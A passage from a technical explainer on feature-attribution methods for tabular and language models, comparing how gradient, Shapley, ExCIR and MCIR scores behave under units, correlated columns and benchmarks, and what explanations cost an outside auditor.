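None of these methods is useful for tree ensembles. A tree's prediction stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. For example, the lender's rule gives a score of 1 for an income above 50 and a debt below 20. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so all three methods assign zero to both features, even when the applicant scores 1 and the baseline scores 0.

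Gradient passes also require the network's weights. An auditor who can only query the model can estimate the slopes by changing each feature slightly, one at a time. With 20 features, this takes 21 predictions for each point on the line. Integrated Gradients would then need 1.05 million evaluations for the standard job, about half as many as Kernel SHAP with a single baseline. The estimates would be useless, though, if the owner rounded the predictions too coarsely to show the effects of such small changes.

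### Units and zero points in the loan example

The applicant again has an income of 80 and a debt of 10. Each cell gives income's attribution and then debt's.

| Method | Original columns | Income in tens of thousands | Income measured from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.02, −0.05 | 0.2, −0.05 | 0.02, −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 1.6, −0.5 | 1.6, −0.5 | 0.6, −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from the average row | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5 |

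Saliency ranks debt first when both columns are in thousands of dollars, but income first when income is in tens of thousands. The first ranking is meaningful because the two columns share a unit, so it shows that paying off a thousand dollars of debt raises the score two and a half times as much as earning a thousand dollars more. A slope per dollar can't be compared this way with a slope per year of age. Standardizing the columns makes the slopes 0.4 for income and −0.5 for debt, the same as LIME's coefficients without binning.

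Gradient times input stays the same when a column's units change, because the slope shrinks by the same factor as the value grows. But moving the column's zero point changes the attribution. If a model adds 0.01 for each calendar year, an account opened in 2015 gets an attribution of 20.15, or 0.15 if the column counts years since 2000. For a weighted sum, the method compares the applicant with a row of zeros. Debt therefore gets −0.5, because a debt of 10 is worse than no debt, even though it is better than the average debt of 20.

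Integrated Gradients gives the same result in all three versions if the analyst converts the baseline along with the data. Captum uses a baseline of zeros if the analyst doesn't supply one. With the raw loan columns, that baseline gives the same attributions as gradient times input, 1.6 and −0.5. With standardized columns, zero is the mean, so the attributions are 0.6 and 0.5. The default is therefore reasonable for standardized data but arbitrary for raw data.

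Taking the logarithm of a column can change the Integrated Gradients attributions even if the analyst converts the baseline correctly, whereas Shapley values stay the same under any one-to-one recoding. Suppose the model multiplies two features, which are 1 and 1 in the baseline and 4 and 2 in the explained row. Integrated Gradients attributes 4.5 to the first feature and 2.5 to the second. If the first column stores logarithms, the attributions become 4.84 and 2.16, because the method follows a straight line from the baseline to the row, and a straight line on the logarithmic scale is a curve on the original scale. Baseline Shapley values are 4.5 and 2.5 in both cases.

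### The constant-shift experiment

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested how shifting the inputs' zero point affects explanations of an image classifier. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from pixel values between 0 and 1, with 98.3% accuracy. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images, changing only the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks therefore gave the same prediction for every image.

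The plain gradients were identical for both networks, but gradient times input produced different maps. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also produced different maps, because zero meant black in the first encoding and white in the second. When the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, Integrated Gradients produced the same maps for both networks, because that value shifted with the inputs.

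The lowest-value baseline failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image, shifting some pixels more than others. The checkerboard appeared in the explanations. They also calculated a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

An analyst could do the same with a table, for example by measuring the loan applicant's income from 79.5. The income value would then be 0.5, and multiplying it by the slope of 0.02 would give a gradient-times-input score of only 0.01.

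The experiment is strong evidence against fixed rules such as "use zeros" or "use the lowest value", but not against Integrated Gradients with a properly converted baseline, because the attributions would not have changed if Kindermans and colleagues had also added the checkerboard to the original black baseline. Columns in a table usually have different zero points, so the same number is rarely a good baseline for all of them. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalizing the data can protect many methods from a particular shift, but not from every transformation.

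An analyst can also choose the baseline to suit the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own values for features they can't change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can act on. But a lender could use the same method to give sex zero attribution for everyone, so an auditor needs to see the baselines.

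### How Integrated Gradients differs from Shapley values

Baseline Shapley values compare the same two rows as Integrated Gradients but switch each feature from its baseline value to its real value in one step. The two methods agree when the model is a weighted sum of the features but can disagree when features interact.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on the function (x₁ + x₂)³, explaining the row x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 against a baseline of zeros. The output rises from 0 to 216. Both features have the same slope at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the row, so Integrated Gradients divides the 216 in proportion to their values, giving 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂. For the Shapley values, x₁ adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, an average of 170, while x₂ adds 1 or 91, an average of 46. They find the proportional split "a bit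 more principled".

Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values differ more sharply when a model outputs the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a lender calculates one credit limit from income and another from savings, and offers the smaller of the two. Both limits are 0 in the baseline, and the applicant's are 1 and 3. The first limit is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline to the applicant, so Integrated Gradients attributes the entire increase of 1 to it. Baseline Shapley values give each limit 0.5, because raising only one of them would leave the offer at 0.

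Sundararajan and colleagues use these numbers and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. The first answer is more useful to an applicant who wants a larger offer, because raising the second limit would not increase the offer. Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar example with limits of 5 and 1, but their own definition gives 0.5 each.

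Integrated Gradients is closely related to Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's change into many small steps and treat each step as a separate player in the Shapley formula. As the steps get smaller, the paths made by taking them in random order stay closer to the straight line from the baseline to the input, and for a smooth model the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

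They also give a set of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. One is proportionality, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims in the original 2017 paper, and provide four new characterizations of the method, so its theoretical justification no longer depends on those claims.

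### Correlated columns

A slope measures how the score changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. In the loan model that subtracts the income copy, the slope for income is 1.02 per thousand dollars. A real $1,000 raise would also change the copy, so the score would rise by only 0.02.

The same problem occurs without duplicate columns. If income and debt have a correlation of 0.5, people who earn a thousand dollars more score only 0.0075 higher on average, because they also owe more, but the slope for income is still 0.02. Gradient methods don't account for this correlation because they use only the model.

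Integrated Gradients avoids some of the impossible rows that Shapley methods create. If income equals its copy in both the baseline and the explained row, the columns are also equal at every point between those rows. The attributions are no more sensible, though, because each slope still measures the effect of changing one column while holding the other fixed. In the third loan model, income gets 30.6 and the copy gets −30, the same as their marginal Shapley values.

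Other points on the line can be unrealistic. The midpoint between a 35-year-old who works and a 75-year-old who retired ten years ago is a 55-year-old who retired five years ago. If the table has yes/no columns for owning and renting, the midpoint between an owner and a tenant has 0.5 in both. No one in the training data has those values, so the data do little to constrain the network's slopes there.

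Intermediate points may also explain why Integrated Gradients did poorly in a test on text. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give a special response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. Integrated Gradients scored 0.04 on a measure of how much credit went to the trigger, while removing parts of the prompt one at a time scored a perfect 1. They cite earlier research suggesting that a straight-line path is unsuitable for text because nothing exists halfway between two words.

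### Expected Gradients

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced Expected Gradients, which replaces the single baseline with many. In the formula given by innsight's *Expected Gradients*, an R implementation, the attribution is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)),

where each sample takes a random background row as x′ and a random α between 0 and 1. With enough samples, the attributions add up to the difference between the explained prediction and the average prediction.

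Using many baselines can capture effects that a single average row misses. For the lender who penalizes unusually low or high debts, Integrated Gradients from the average row gives an average debt of 20 an attribution of zero. Expected Gradients gives it 1, as does Kernel SHAP with the full background.

The SHAP library takes 200 samples per row by default, so the standard job needs 200,000 gradient passes, four times as many as Integrated Gradients. The result also varies between runs. In the loan example with a large background, the standard errors would be about 0.03 for income and 0.04 for debt, and about 1.4% of runs would wrongly rank debt first.

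Expected Gradients only partly solves the problem of correlated columns. Every baseline is a real row, which avoids the unrealistic baseline that averaging rows can produce. But the points between the baseline and the explained row can still be unrealistic, and each slope still measures the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. According to Captum, its version assumes independent features.

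### Accuracy compared with LIME and SHAP

Gradient methods appeared to clearly do best in *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark for tabular data. It compared explainers on eight datasets, using logistic regressions and small neural networks. For the logistic regressions, it checked whether each explainer ranked the features in the same order as the model's coefficients. On home-loan data, saliency and Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 1, LIME had 0.95, and SHAP and gradient times input had 0.29.

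This result follows almost entirely from treating the model's coefficients as the right answer. A logistic regression's coefficients are its slopes on the log-odds scale, so saliency was bound to match them. Agarwal and colleagues also ran Integrated Gradients without multiplying by the change in the feature, which turned it into an average slope. Under their test, the correct ranking in the loan example would put debt first for every applicant, so SHAP would be scored as wrong for putting income first for the applicant who earns 80.

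They also added a little random noise to each explainer's top features and measured how much the predicted probability changed. For a neural network trained on diabetes data, the change was 0.074 for saliency, Integrated Gradients and LIME, 0.056 for SHAP and 0.034 for a random ranking. This test does not use the coefficients, but it still favours explainers that report slopes because it measures the effect of small changes.

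Lee and colleagues designed tasks for which they knew how the output should depend on each feature. They calculated the correct attributions by replacing features with baseline values, usually zero. The table gives the mean squared errors of the attributions for networks trained on these tasks.

| Task | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley, random orderings | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
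|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Features that cancel others | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.574 | 0.253 |
| Interacting features | 0.124 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.131 | 0.104 |
| Logical AND | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.187 | 0.072 |
| Logical OR | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.180 | 0.063 |
| Zeros that matter | 0.953 | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.301 | 0.247 |

Integrated Gradients was about as accurate as Shapley values from random orderings on most of these tasks, and the differences were small compared with the variation between trials. Gradient times input did worst on the last task because it always assigns zero attribution to a feature whose value is zero, so a heart rate of zero would get no credit for a prediction of severe heart trouble.

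Kernel SHAP's large errors here are more likely to come from too few samples than from the method's definition, because with every coalition included it would give the same values as random orderings. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the errors to its linear surrogate.

Integrated Gradients did worse on a network that Lee and colleagues built by hand for the cancellation task. Its error was 0.175, compared with 0.055 for random orderings. When one feature cancelled another, the network's hidden units switched off, so the slopes were zero and neither feature got any credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that this problem affects trained networks less because they spread the cancellation over many units.

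Integrated Gradients did less well in a newer benchmark. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained neural networks on three artificial tasks with 20 features each and compared the explainers' rankings with the correct ones. The table shows the average rank correlations and the time to explain 1,000 rows.

| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
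| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 points | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2 |
| LIME, 1,000 artificial rows | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 15 |
| SHAP, 200 background rows | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 33 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.02–0.1 |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. It adjusts each row's slopes to emphasize patterns common across the training data, then multiplies each slope by its feature's distance from the mean. At the measured speeds, explaining a million decisions would take about nine hours with SHAP, 33 minutes with Integrated Gradients and under two minutes with AGOP-IxG.

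The correct rankings in this benchmark came from the formulas that generated the data, not from the networks. The networks fitted their training data perfectly but misclassified 8% to 16% of test rows, so they had probably learned some noise. An explainer would therefore score lower for accurately reporting a network's use of a noise column than for smoothing it away. This may partly explain why SHAP and AGOP-IxG did better than the simpler gradient methods.

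The SHAP results came from the library's explainer for deep networks, which doesn't compute exact Shapley values. It works through a network layer by layer, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that its results can depend on how the network arranges a calculation. For example, if a model multiplies three features and all three go from 0 to 1, each should get a third of the credit. If the network multiplies the first two and then multiplies the result by the third, the explainer would instead give them a quarter, a quarter and a half.

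Katakam found almost no difference between the five methods on real income and credit-default data. Katakam replaced each method's top features with their averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. The methods' scores were within about 2.5% of one another, with Integrated Gradients best on the income data and LIME best on the credit data. Replacing the top 5% to 10% of features even raised accuracy slightly on the income data for most methods, probably because correlated columns could substitute for them. This test measures only the overall ranking of features, not the explanations of individual predictions.

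SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed almost equally in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which used features from inside a language model instead of table columns. The experiment changed 116 of these features and compared the effects with the attributions. For small neural networks, the correlation between attributed and measured importance was 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for Integrated Gradients. Neither method reliably predicted whether a feature would raise or lower the output.

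## ExCIR and MCIR: scores computed from predictions already made

ExCIR (Explainability through Correlation Impact Ratio) compares each column with predictions the model has already made and measures how consistently the two move together. Unlike most of the explainers described so far, it neither runs the model on altered rows nor needs access to the model's internals. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* as a way to get scores that take little computation and don't depend on units.

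### The score and its cost

To score one column, ExCIR takes these steps:

1. Find the centre of the column, defined as the midpoint between its lower and upper quartiles, and subtract it from every value. Do the same for the predictions.
2. In each row, multiply the centred value by the centred prediction. The product is positive if both are above their centres or both are below.
3. Add up the products to get N, and add up their absolute values to get D.
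4. Report ½ × (1 + N/D), or ½ if D is zero.

A score of 1 means the column and the prediction are on the same side of their centres in every row that counts, and a score of 0 means they are always on opposite sides. If the two cases balance, the score is ½.

For the standard job, ExCIR needs 1,000 model evaluations, one per row, or none if the lender has stored the predictions. It also needs about 20,000 multiplications and some sorting to find the quartiles. Permutation importance needs 101,000 model evaluations. ExCIR needs no background data, but it gives only a global ranking.

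### Shifts and rescaling

Suppose an analyst replaces a column x with a × x + b, where a is positive. The quartiles change in the same way, and so does the centre, so subtracting the centre removes b. Every centred value, and therefore every product, is multiplied by a. N and D are multiplied by a too, so N/D stays the same. Rescaling the predictions in this way also leaves N/D unchanged, for the same reason.

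If a is negative, N changes sign and D does not, so a score of s becomes 1 − s. ExCIR therefore does not fully meet Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's condition, which allows any nonzero factor. Taking logarithms can also change the score, because it changes the relative sizes of the products. Sengupta and colleagues claim at one point that the scores for a class are insensitive to any "monotone rescaling" of the model's output, but their proof covers only straight-line changes, and switching from log-odds to probabilities can change the scores.

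### Scores for the loan model

If the inputs are bell-shaped and a column has a correlation of r with the predictions, then with many rows

N/D = πr / (2 × [√(1 − r²) + r × arcsin r]).

In the loan example, this gives:

| Column | Correlation with the loan score | ExCIR score | Distance from ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Income copy, unread by the model | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
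| A column unrelated to income and debt | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Debt | −0.78 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

Sorting by score puts debt last, below a column unrelated to the loan, whereas permutation importance puts it first. Sorting by distance from ½ would also put debt first. Sengupta and colleagues describe a feature as important if it tends to move in the same direction as the output. They sort features by score and compare the top eight, but give no rule for recognizing strong negative influences. An analyst using ExCIR should therefore rank features by how far their scores are from ½.

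The unread copy gets the same score as income because ExCIR scores don't depend on how the model reached its predictions. For the same reason, all three loan models get the same ExCIR scores, without the extreme attributions that Kernel SHAP gives the third. But an auditor couldn't use ExCIR to find out whether a model reads a forbidden column.

A column the model uses can also look irrelevant. If income and debt had a correlation of 0.8, high earners would owe so much more that their average loan score would be no higher than anyone else's. Income would then score exactly ½, although its weight in the model would still be 0.02. The same happens with a curved effect. If the lender scored applicants only by the penalty for unusually low or high debts, debt would determine every prediction but still score ½, because the products for low and high debts would cancel.

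### Scoring groups of columns

BlockCIR, the grouped version, adds up the products of all the columns in a group before calculating the ratio. Sengupta and colleagues give two formulas for the group score and treat them as equal. One is the share of D that comes from rows where the group's sum is positive or zero. The other, which their algorithm uses, is ½ × (1 + N/D).

The formulas agree only if all the products within a row have the same sign. For the applicant with an income of 80, a debt of 10 and a loan score of 1.1, the centred values are 30, −10 and 1.1, so the products are 33 for income and −11 for debt. Their sum is positive, so the first formula counts the whole row as moving together and gives 1. The second gives ½ × (1 + 22/44) = 0.75.

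Units matter again for groups. The paper's invariance result multiplies every column by the same constant, but an analyst may well change the units of only one. Using the second formula for all applicants, income and debt as a group score:

- 0.60 with both in thousands of dollars
- 0.91 with income in dollars and debt in thousands
- 0.04 with debt in dollars and income in thousands.

The column with the larger numbers dominates the sums, so the group gets almost the same score as that column alone. Standardizing both columns first would remove the effect of units, but the group would then score only 0.45 because the opposite directions of income and debt nearly cancel, even though together they completely determine the loan score. BlockCIR is better suited to columns that share a unit and move the same way, such as several sensors measuring one temperature.

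### Runtime and accuracy in tests

In one comparison, ExCIR took 0.17 seconds, LIME 12.91 and SHAP 24.89. ExCIR was therefore about 76 times as fast as LIME (the paper's text gives roughly 40) and 146 times as fast as SHAP. Its ranking agreed well with SHAP's: the Kendall correlation was 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its correlation with LIME's ranking was 0.51.

ExCIR's agreement with the true importance was only 0.29 on Friedman's artificial benchmark. The usual version of that benchmark includes a squared term, centred on the middle of its input's range, that ExCIR can't detect.

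Sengupta and colleagues also measured how well models predict from only the eight features that each method ranks highest. Averaged over many datasets, ExCIR did worst of the seven methods:

| Method | Accuracy (classification) | R² (regression) |
|---|---|---|
| ExCIR | 0.622 | 0.645 |
| Permutation importance | 0.766 | 0.867 |
| Importance built into the tree model | 0.769 | 0.867 |

Results varied a lot between datasets, but one would expect a gap like this if strong negative influences ranked at the bottom.

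To save more time, they suggest running ExCIR on 20% to 40% of the rows. With 20%, the runtime on three datasets fell from 18.3 to 4.1 seconds, from 25.7 to 5.3 and from 42.9 to 7.9. However, they write that most of the runtime went to retraining the model, so these savings are a poor measure of how much faster ExCIR itself ran. Agreement with the full-data result was perfect on a diabetes dataset but only 0.263 on weather-station data, even with 60% of the rows, and 0.085 on heartbeat data with 20%. ExCIR needs so little computation that using fewer rows is rarely worth this loss of agreement, unless the predictions still have to be made.

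### A different formula with the same name

One test result does not fit the published formula. For an input with a wave-shaped effect, the ExCIR score was 0.0046, which Sengupta and colleagues present as a failure to detect the relationship. Under the formula ½ × (1 + N/D), such a failure would give a score near 0.5. A score of 0.0046 would mean that the input and the prediction move in almost exactly opposite directions. The test may have used another version of the score. *Balancing Explainability-Accuracy of Complex Models* (2023) had already introduced a correlation impact ratio for independent features, in which zero means almost no impact.

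A follow-up paper does use a different formula. Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, define the score of a feature x with predictions y as

n × [(x̄ − m)² + (ȳ − m)²] / [Σ(xⱼ − m)² + Σ(yⱼ − m)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, m is the midpoint between them and n is the number of rows. In the loan example, income scores 0.76. If the lender measures income from 50 instead of from zero, the score falls to 0.

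This version depends on the zero point, but its more basic problem is that it can't measure whether income and the loan score are related. Nothing in the formula multiplies a row's feature value by that row's prediction, so shuffling the incomes among the applicants leaves the score the same. The follow-up paper also redefines BlockCIR as the score of a weighted average of the group's columns. Anyone reading an "ExCIR" result needs to know which formula produced it.

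### The paper's comparison with other explainers

The 2025 ExCIR paper includes a summary table that presents ExCIR as the only option with both low cost and invariance. Several of its entries are too broad:

| Family | Cost in the paper's table | Invariance in the paper's table | How well the entries hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | High | No | Permutation importance is invariant to any one-to-one recoding, and LIME's default settings are invariant to units |
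| Gradients | Low to medium | No, sensitive to scale | True of saliency, but Integrated Gradients is invariant to units and zero points if the analyst converts the baseline |
| Shapley | Very high | Yes, by definition | The cost is very high for Kernel SHAP, but exact values for tree ensembles often take under a second |
| ExCIR | Single pass | Shifts and positive rescaling | True for single columns, but not for groups whose columns change units separately |

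The "no" for perturbation is correct for some methods, such as replacing a value with zero, where the result depends on the column's zero point. The "yes" for Shapley methods holds even when a column is converted to logarithms, which ExCIR's invariance does not cover, as long as the analyst converts the background data too.

When a model divides its weight between income and a copy of it, their marginal Shapley values still add up to income's original 0.6, even though the table also lists a "double-count risk" for Shapley methods. ExCIR gives both income and the copy the full 0.91, which is closer to counting the same information twice. BlockCIR can replace the two ExCIR scores with one, but permutation importance and Shapley values also have grouped versions.

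### MCIR: what a column adds to its neighbours

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, changed the question. MCIR (Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio) measures what a column reveals about the predictions beyond what similar columns already reveal. For each column, the procedure first picks a few strongly correlated columns as its neighbours. It then estimates two amounts of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. U is the information the column adds about the predictions once the neighbours are known, and J is the information in the column and its neighbours together. The score is

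2U / (U + J).

It ranges from 0, when the column adds nothing, to 1, when the neighbours reveal nothing on their own.

Suppose the loan data include a noisy copy of income that the model doesn't use. If the copy's correlation with income is 0.9 and each column is the other's neighbour, income scores 0.38 and the copy scores 0. At a correlation of 0.99, income's score falls to 0.05. With an exact copy, both score 0, even though the model uses income. A lender could lower a forbidden column's score by adding a closely correlated column to the table, without changing the model.

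Columns without neighbours have the opposite problem. Their U and J are equal, so any such column that carries even a trace of information about the predictions scores 1. Debt would score 1, and so would an isolated column with a tiny weight. Sengupta and colleagues exclude this case from their comparisons of rankings, but it still arises in their procedure when no other column is correlated enough to count as a neighbour. A score of 1 in this case is not a sign of great importance.

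In theory, one-to-one recodings, such as taking logarithms, do not change MCIR, because they do not change how much information a column carries. The main estimator uses only the ranks of the values, so it keeps this property for transformations that preserve or reverse their order. However, taking a logarithm can change which columns are chosen as neighbours, because that choice uses ordinary correlation and a pair of columns can move across the 0.60 cutoff used in the main experiments.

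MCIR needs no model evaluations beyond the original predictions, but estimating information takes longer than adding up products. With 2,000 rows, the rank-based estimator took 0.45 seconds for 20 features and 451 seconds for 561, while a nearest-neighbour estimator took 4.4 and 140 seconds respectively. Another implementation handled the 561 features in under six seconds, including the choice of neighbours, so run time depends heavily on the software. Automatic selection between the two estimators took 82 to 297 seconds with 3,000 rows and did not reliably pick the better one. In a test with simulated household electricity data, the two estimators' top-ten lists shared only about six features on average.

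MCIR did best when Sengupta and colleagues added near-copies of an important column to those data. With eight copies, the original column kept 51% of the total attribution under MCIR, 19% under permutation importance and 5% under TreeSHAP. They caution that the result depends on how the procedure orders and selects neighbours. Spreading the credit across the copies may also be right for an audit, because a forest trained on near-copies probably uses many of them.

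On real data, the results were mixed:

- **Image features:** Removing the 128 features that MCIR ranked highest, out of 2,048, lowered a classifier's accuracy from 96% to 84%. The three other methods tested lowered it to between 87% and 90%.
- **Electricity demand in five Norwegian areas:** Removing features in MCIR's order reduced accuracy more slowly than using TreeSHAP or either of two simpler measures of dependence, in every area. MCIR took about 0.1 seconds for 200 rows, but TreeSHAP took less than 0.3.
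- **Activity data from smartphones:** Rankings from subsets of the data agreed less with the full ranking for MCIR than for SHAP, even when any member of a correlated group counted as a match.

MCIR can also choose the wrong neighbours when features interact. In a simulation where one input was a noisy product of two others, MCIR's top five features included, on average, only 61% of the three that directly determined the output. Permutation importance found all three every time.

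## What explanation costs mean for auditing large models

Most explainers run the model multiple times to explain one prediction. This hardly matters for a small model on the lender's own computer, which may predict thousands of rows in a second, but it matters far more when a provider charges for each call to a large network.

### The price of the standard job

Suppose a provider charges $0.001 per prediction and allows ten predictions per second. Predicting the 1,000 rows of the standard job then costs $1 and takes 100 seconds. Explaining them costs more with almost every method:

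| Explainer | Model evaluations | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCIR | 1,000, or none if the predictions are on file | $1 or nothing | 100 seconds or none |
| Permutation importance | 101,000 | $101 | 2.8 hours |
| Kernel SHAP, single baseline | 2.088 million | $2,088 | 2.4 days |
| LIME | 5 million | $5,000 | 5.8 days |
| SHAP, random orderings | 42 million | $42,000 | 7 weeks |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 background rows | 208.8 million | $208,800 | 8 months |

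At these prices, ExCIR and permutation importance give only a global ranking, while the others explain every row. Explaining a single applicant costs $5 with LIME, $208.80 with Kernel SHAP using the full background, and $2.09 with Kernel SHAP using a single baseline.

Real prices vary widely. *Explanation-Guided Evolution of LLM-driven Feature Engineering* (2026) lists prices for the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. At those rates, a 500-token description of an applicant and a five-token answer would cost about $0.00005, and the full Kernel SHAP job would cost about $11,000. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the reasoning adds $0.001 per answer.

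Very short queries cost even less. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of whether one language model descends from another. The test needs 56 million queries, which would have cost $179.20 at May 2025 prices. An audit can therefore need many queries and still be affordable.

### What an outside auditor can't run

Access to a model can matter more than price. Anyone who has a tree ensemble's trees can often compute exact SHAP values for 1,000 rows in under a second, without paying for predictions. An outsider who can only query the ensemble would pay $208,800 to estimate the same values.

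An outsider can't run LOCO or ordinary gradient methods, although approximating Integrated Gradients with extra queries would cost only $1,050 for the standard job. They may not even be able to run permutation importance, because they may not know which borrowers repaid.

The form of a model's output also limits what an auditor can explain. *Blackbox Model Provenance* notes that some language-model services return only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, or only text. A lender's service might similarly return "approved" or "refused" without a score, and the auditor could then explain only the decision.

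### Asking for less

An auditor who wants only the overall importance of each column can explain fewer rows. In the loan example with bell-shaped columns, debt has a larger average absolute attribution than income, 0.40 against 0.32. Even if every attribution were exact, a random sample of 100 applicants would put the two in the wrong order about 2% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 18% of the time. Explaining 100 rows instead of 1,000 reduces the cost of Kernel SHAP to $20,880.

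Sorting the 20 columns into five groups cuts the cost of the standard job to $3,200, or to $320 with only 100 rows. When columns are grouped, however, a forbidden column needs its own group.

A more efficient estimator, such as ShapleyOG, can cut the price further. Some providers also give discounts. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a bias audit of seven language models, batch processing halved the price of calls to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Batch processing was not available for models reached through OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers.

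Sampling rows doesn't help a lender that owes an explanation to every rejected applicant.

### Tabular foundation models: cheap training, slow predictions

A random forest takes time to train and then predicts quickly. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL skip that training but predict more slowly, because they have to process the training rows whenever they predict.

Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, measure the work by counting connections between rows. In the original TabPFN, the training rows exchange information with one another, and each new row draws information from all of them. With n training rows and m new rows, one call therefore needs

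n(n − 1)/2 + n × m

connections. With 1,000 training rows, predicting a single new row takes 500,500 connections. Predicting 1,000 new rows in one call takes about 1.5 million, or only 1,500 per row. New rows don't draw information from one another, so batching them leaves their predictions unchanged.

The first term grows with the square of the number of training rows. Rundel and colleagues report a recommended maximum of about 1,000 rows for the original TabPFN, while Olsen and Christensen report a default limit of 50,000 for version 2.5. A table with 50,000 training rows has 2,500 times as many connections among them as a table with 1,000. Later versions also pass information between columns, so their exact counts differ.

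In *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, Christoph Molnar timed permutation importance for TabICL on a MacBook Air. It took 104 seconds with 700 training rows and 300 rows to predict. The calculation needed 26 predictions for each of the 300 rows, or 7,800 in total, at about 13 milliseconds each. At that speed, the standard job would take 22 minutes with permutation importance, 19 hours with LIME and 32 days with Kernel SHAP.

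Much of that time is spent reprocessing the same training rows. By the formula, putting all 7,800 of Molnar's rows into one call would halve the number of connections. Rundel and colleagues tried batching on partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Scikit-learn makes a separate call for each value of the feature. Rundel and colleagues' version makes one call for all the values and was much faster, especially with many values to plot. Memory limits how many rows fit into a call.

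Fast training also makes other explainers practical. In Molnar's test, LOCO took about as long as permutation importance on TabICL, because retraining TabICL only means calling it again with one column removed. On a random forest, LOCO took ten times as long as permutation importance. The forest was still much faster overall, although tuning its settings, which Molnar did not do, would have added to its training time.

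Rundel and colleagues apply the same idea to Kernel SHAP. They remove absent columns from both the training rows and the new rows, then predict again, instead of filling in those columns from background rows. For the standard job with 1,000 training rows, their formulas give 3.1 billion connections for this method and 209 billion, or 67 times as many, for averaging over the background.

For a single applicant, removing columns takes about five times as many connections as averaging, because the training rows must be processed again for each coalition. The two methods take about the same number at around five applicants. This comparison assumes that all the artificial rows for averaging fit in one call, which memory limits often prevent.

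In tests on three datasets with six features each, removing columns almost always gave a smaller error than averaging for the same number of connections. But Rundel and colleagues appear to have measured error against exact values from the column-removal method, which would put averaging at a disadvantage. The two methods also measure different things, since removing columns gives credit to the unused income copy, as conditional SHAP does. An outside auditor can remove columns only with control over the training rows, which a lender's prediction service would not normally give.

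### Attribution budgets for language models

A prompt can have hundreds of words, while a loan application has 20 columns. Explainers for text often treat each word or sentence as a feature and replace the absent ones with a placeholder. The placeholder acts like a single baseline, so evaluating each coalition takes only one call to the model.

Words often matter in combination, as when "not" reverses the meaning of the next word. *SPEX* (2025) introduced a method that searches for such interactions among more than 1,000 features. It can fail if more than a few interactions are important. For 100 features, it needs about 20,000 calls to find interactions of up to five features, which would cost $20 per prompt at the illustrative price. *SPEX* warns that this may be too many calls when each one is slow or expensive.

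Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model calls about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. Boosted decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so ProxySPEX queries the model on randomly masked versions of the prompt, fits the trees to the outputs, and reads the main interactions from them. In two of their tasks, about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

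Butler and colleagues set the number of calls at two to eight times n × log₂ n, where n is the number of features. A 400-word film review would therefore need between 6,900 and 27,700 calls, which would cost $7 to $28. On four text and image datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso regression without interactions. Total running time fell by a smaller factor than the number of calls, about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for an image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

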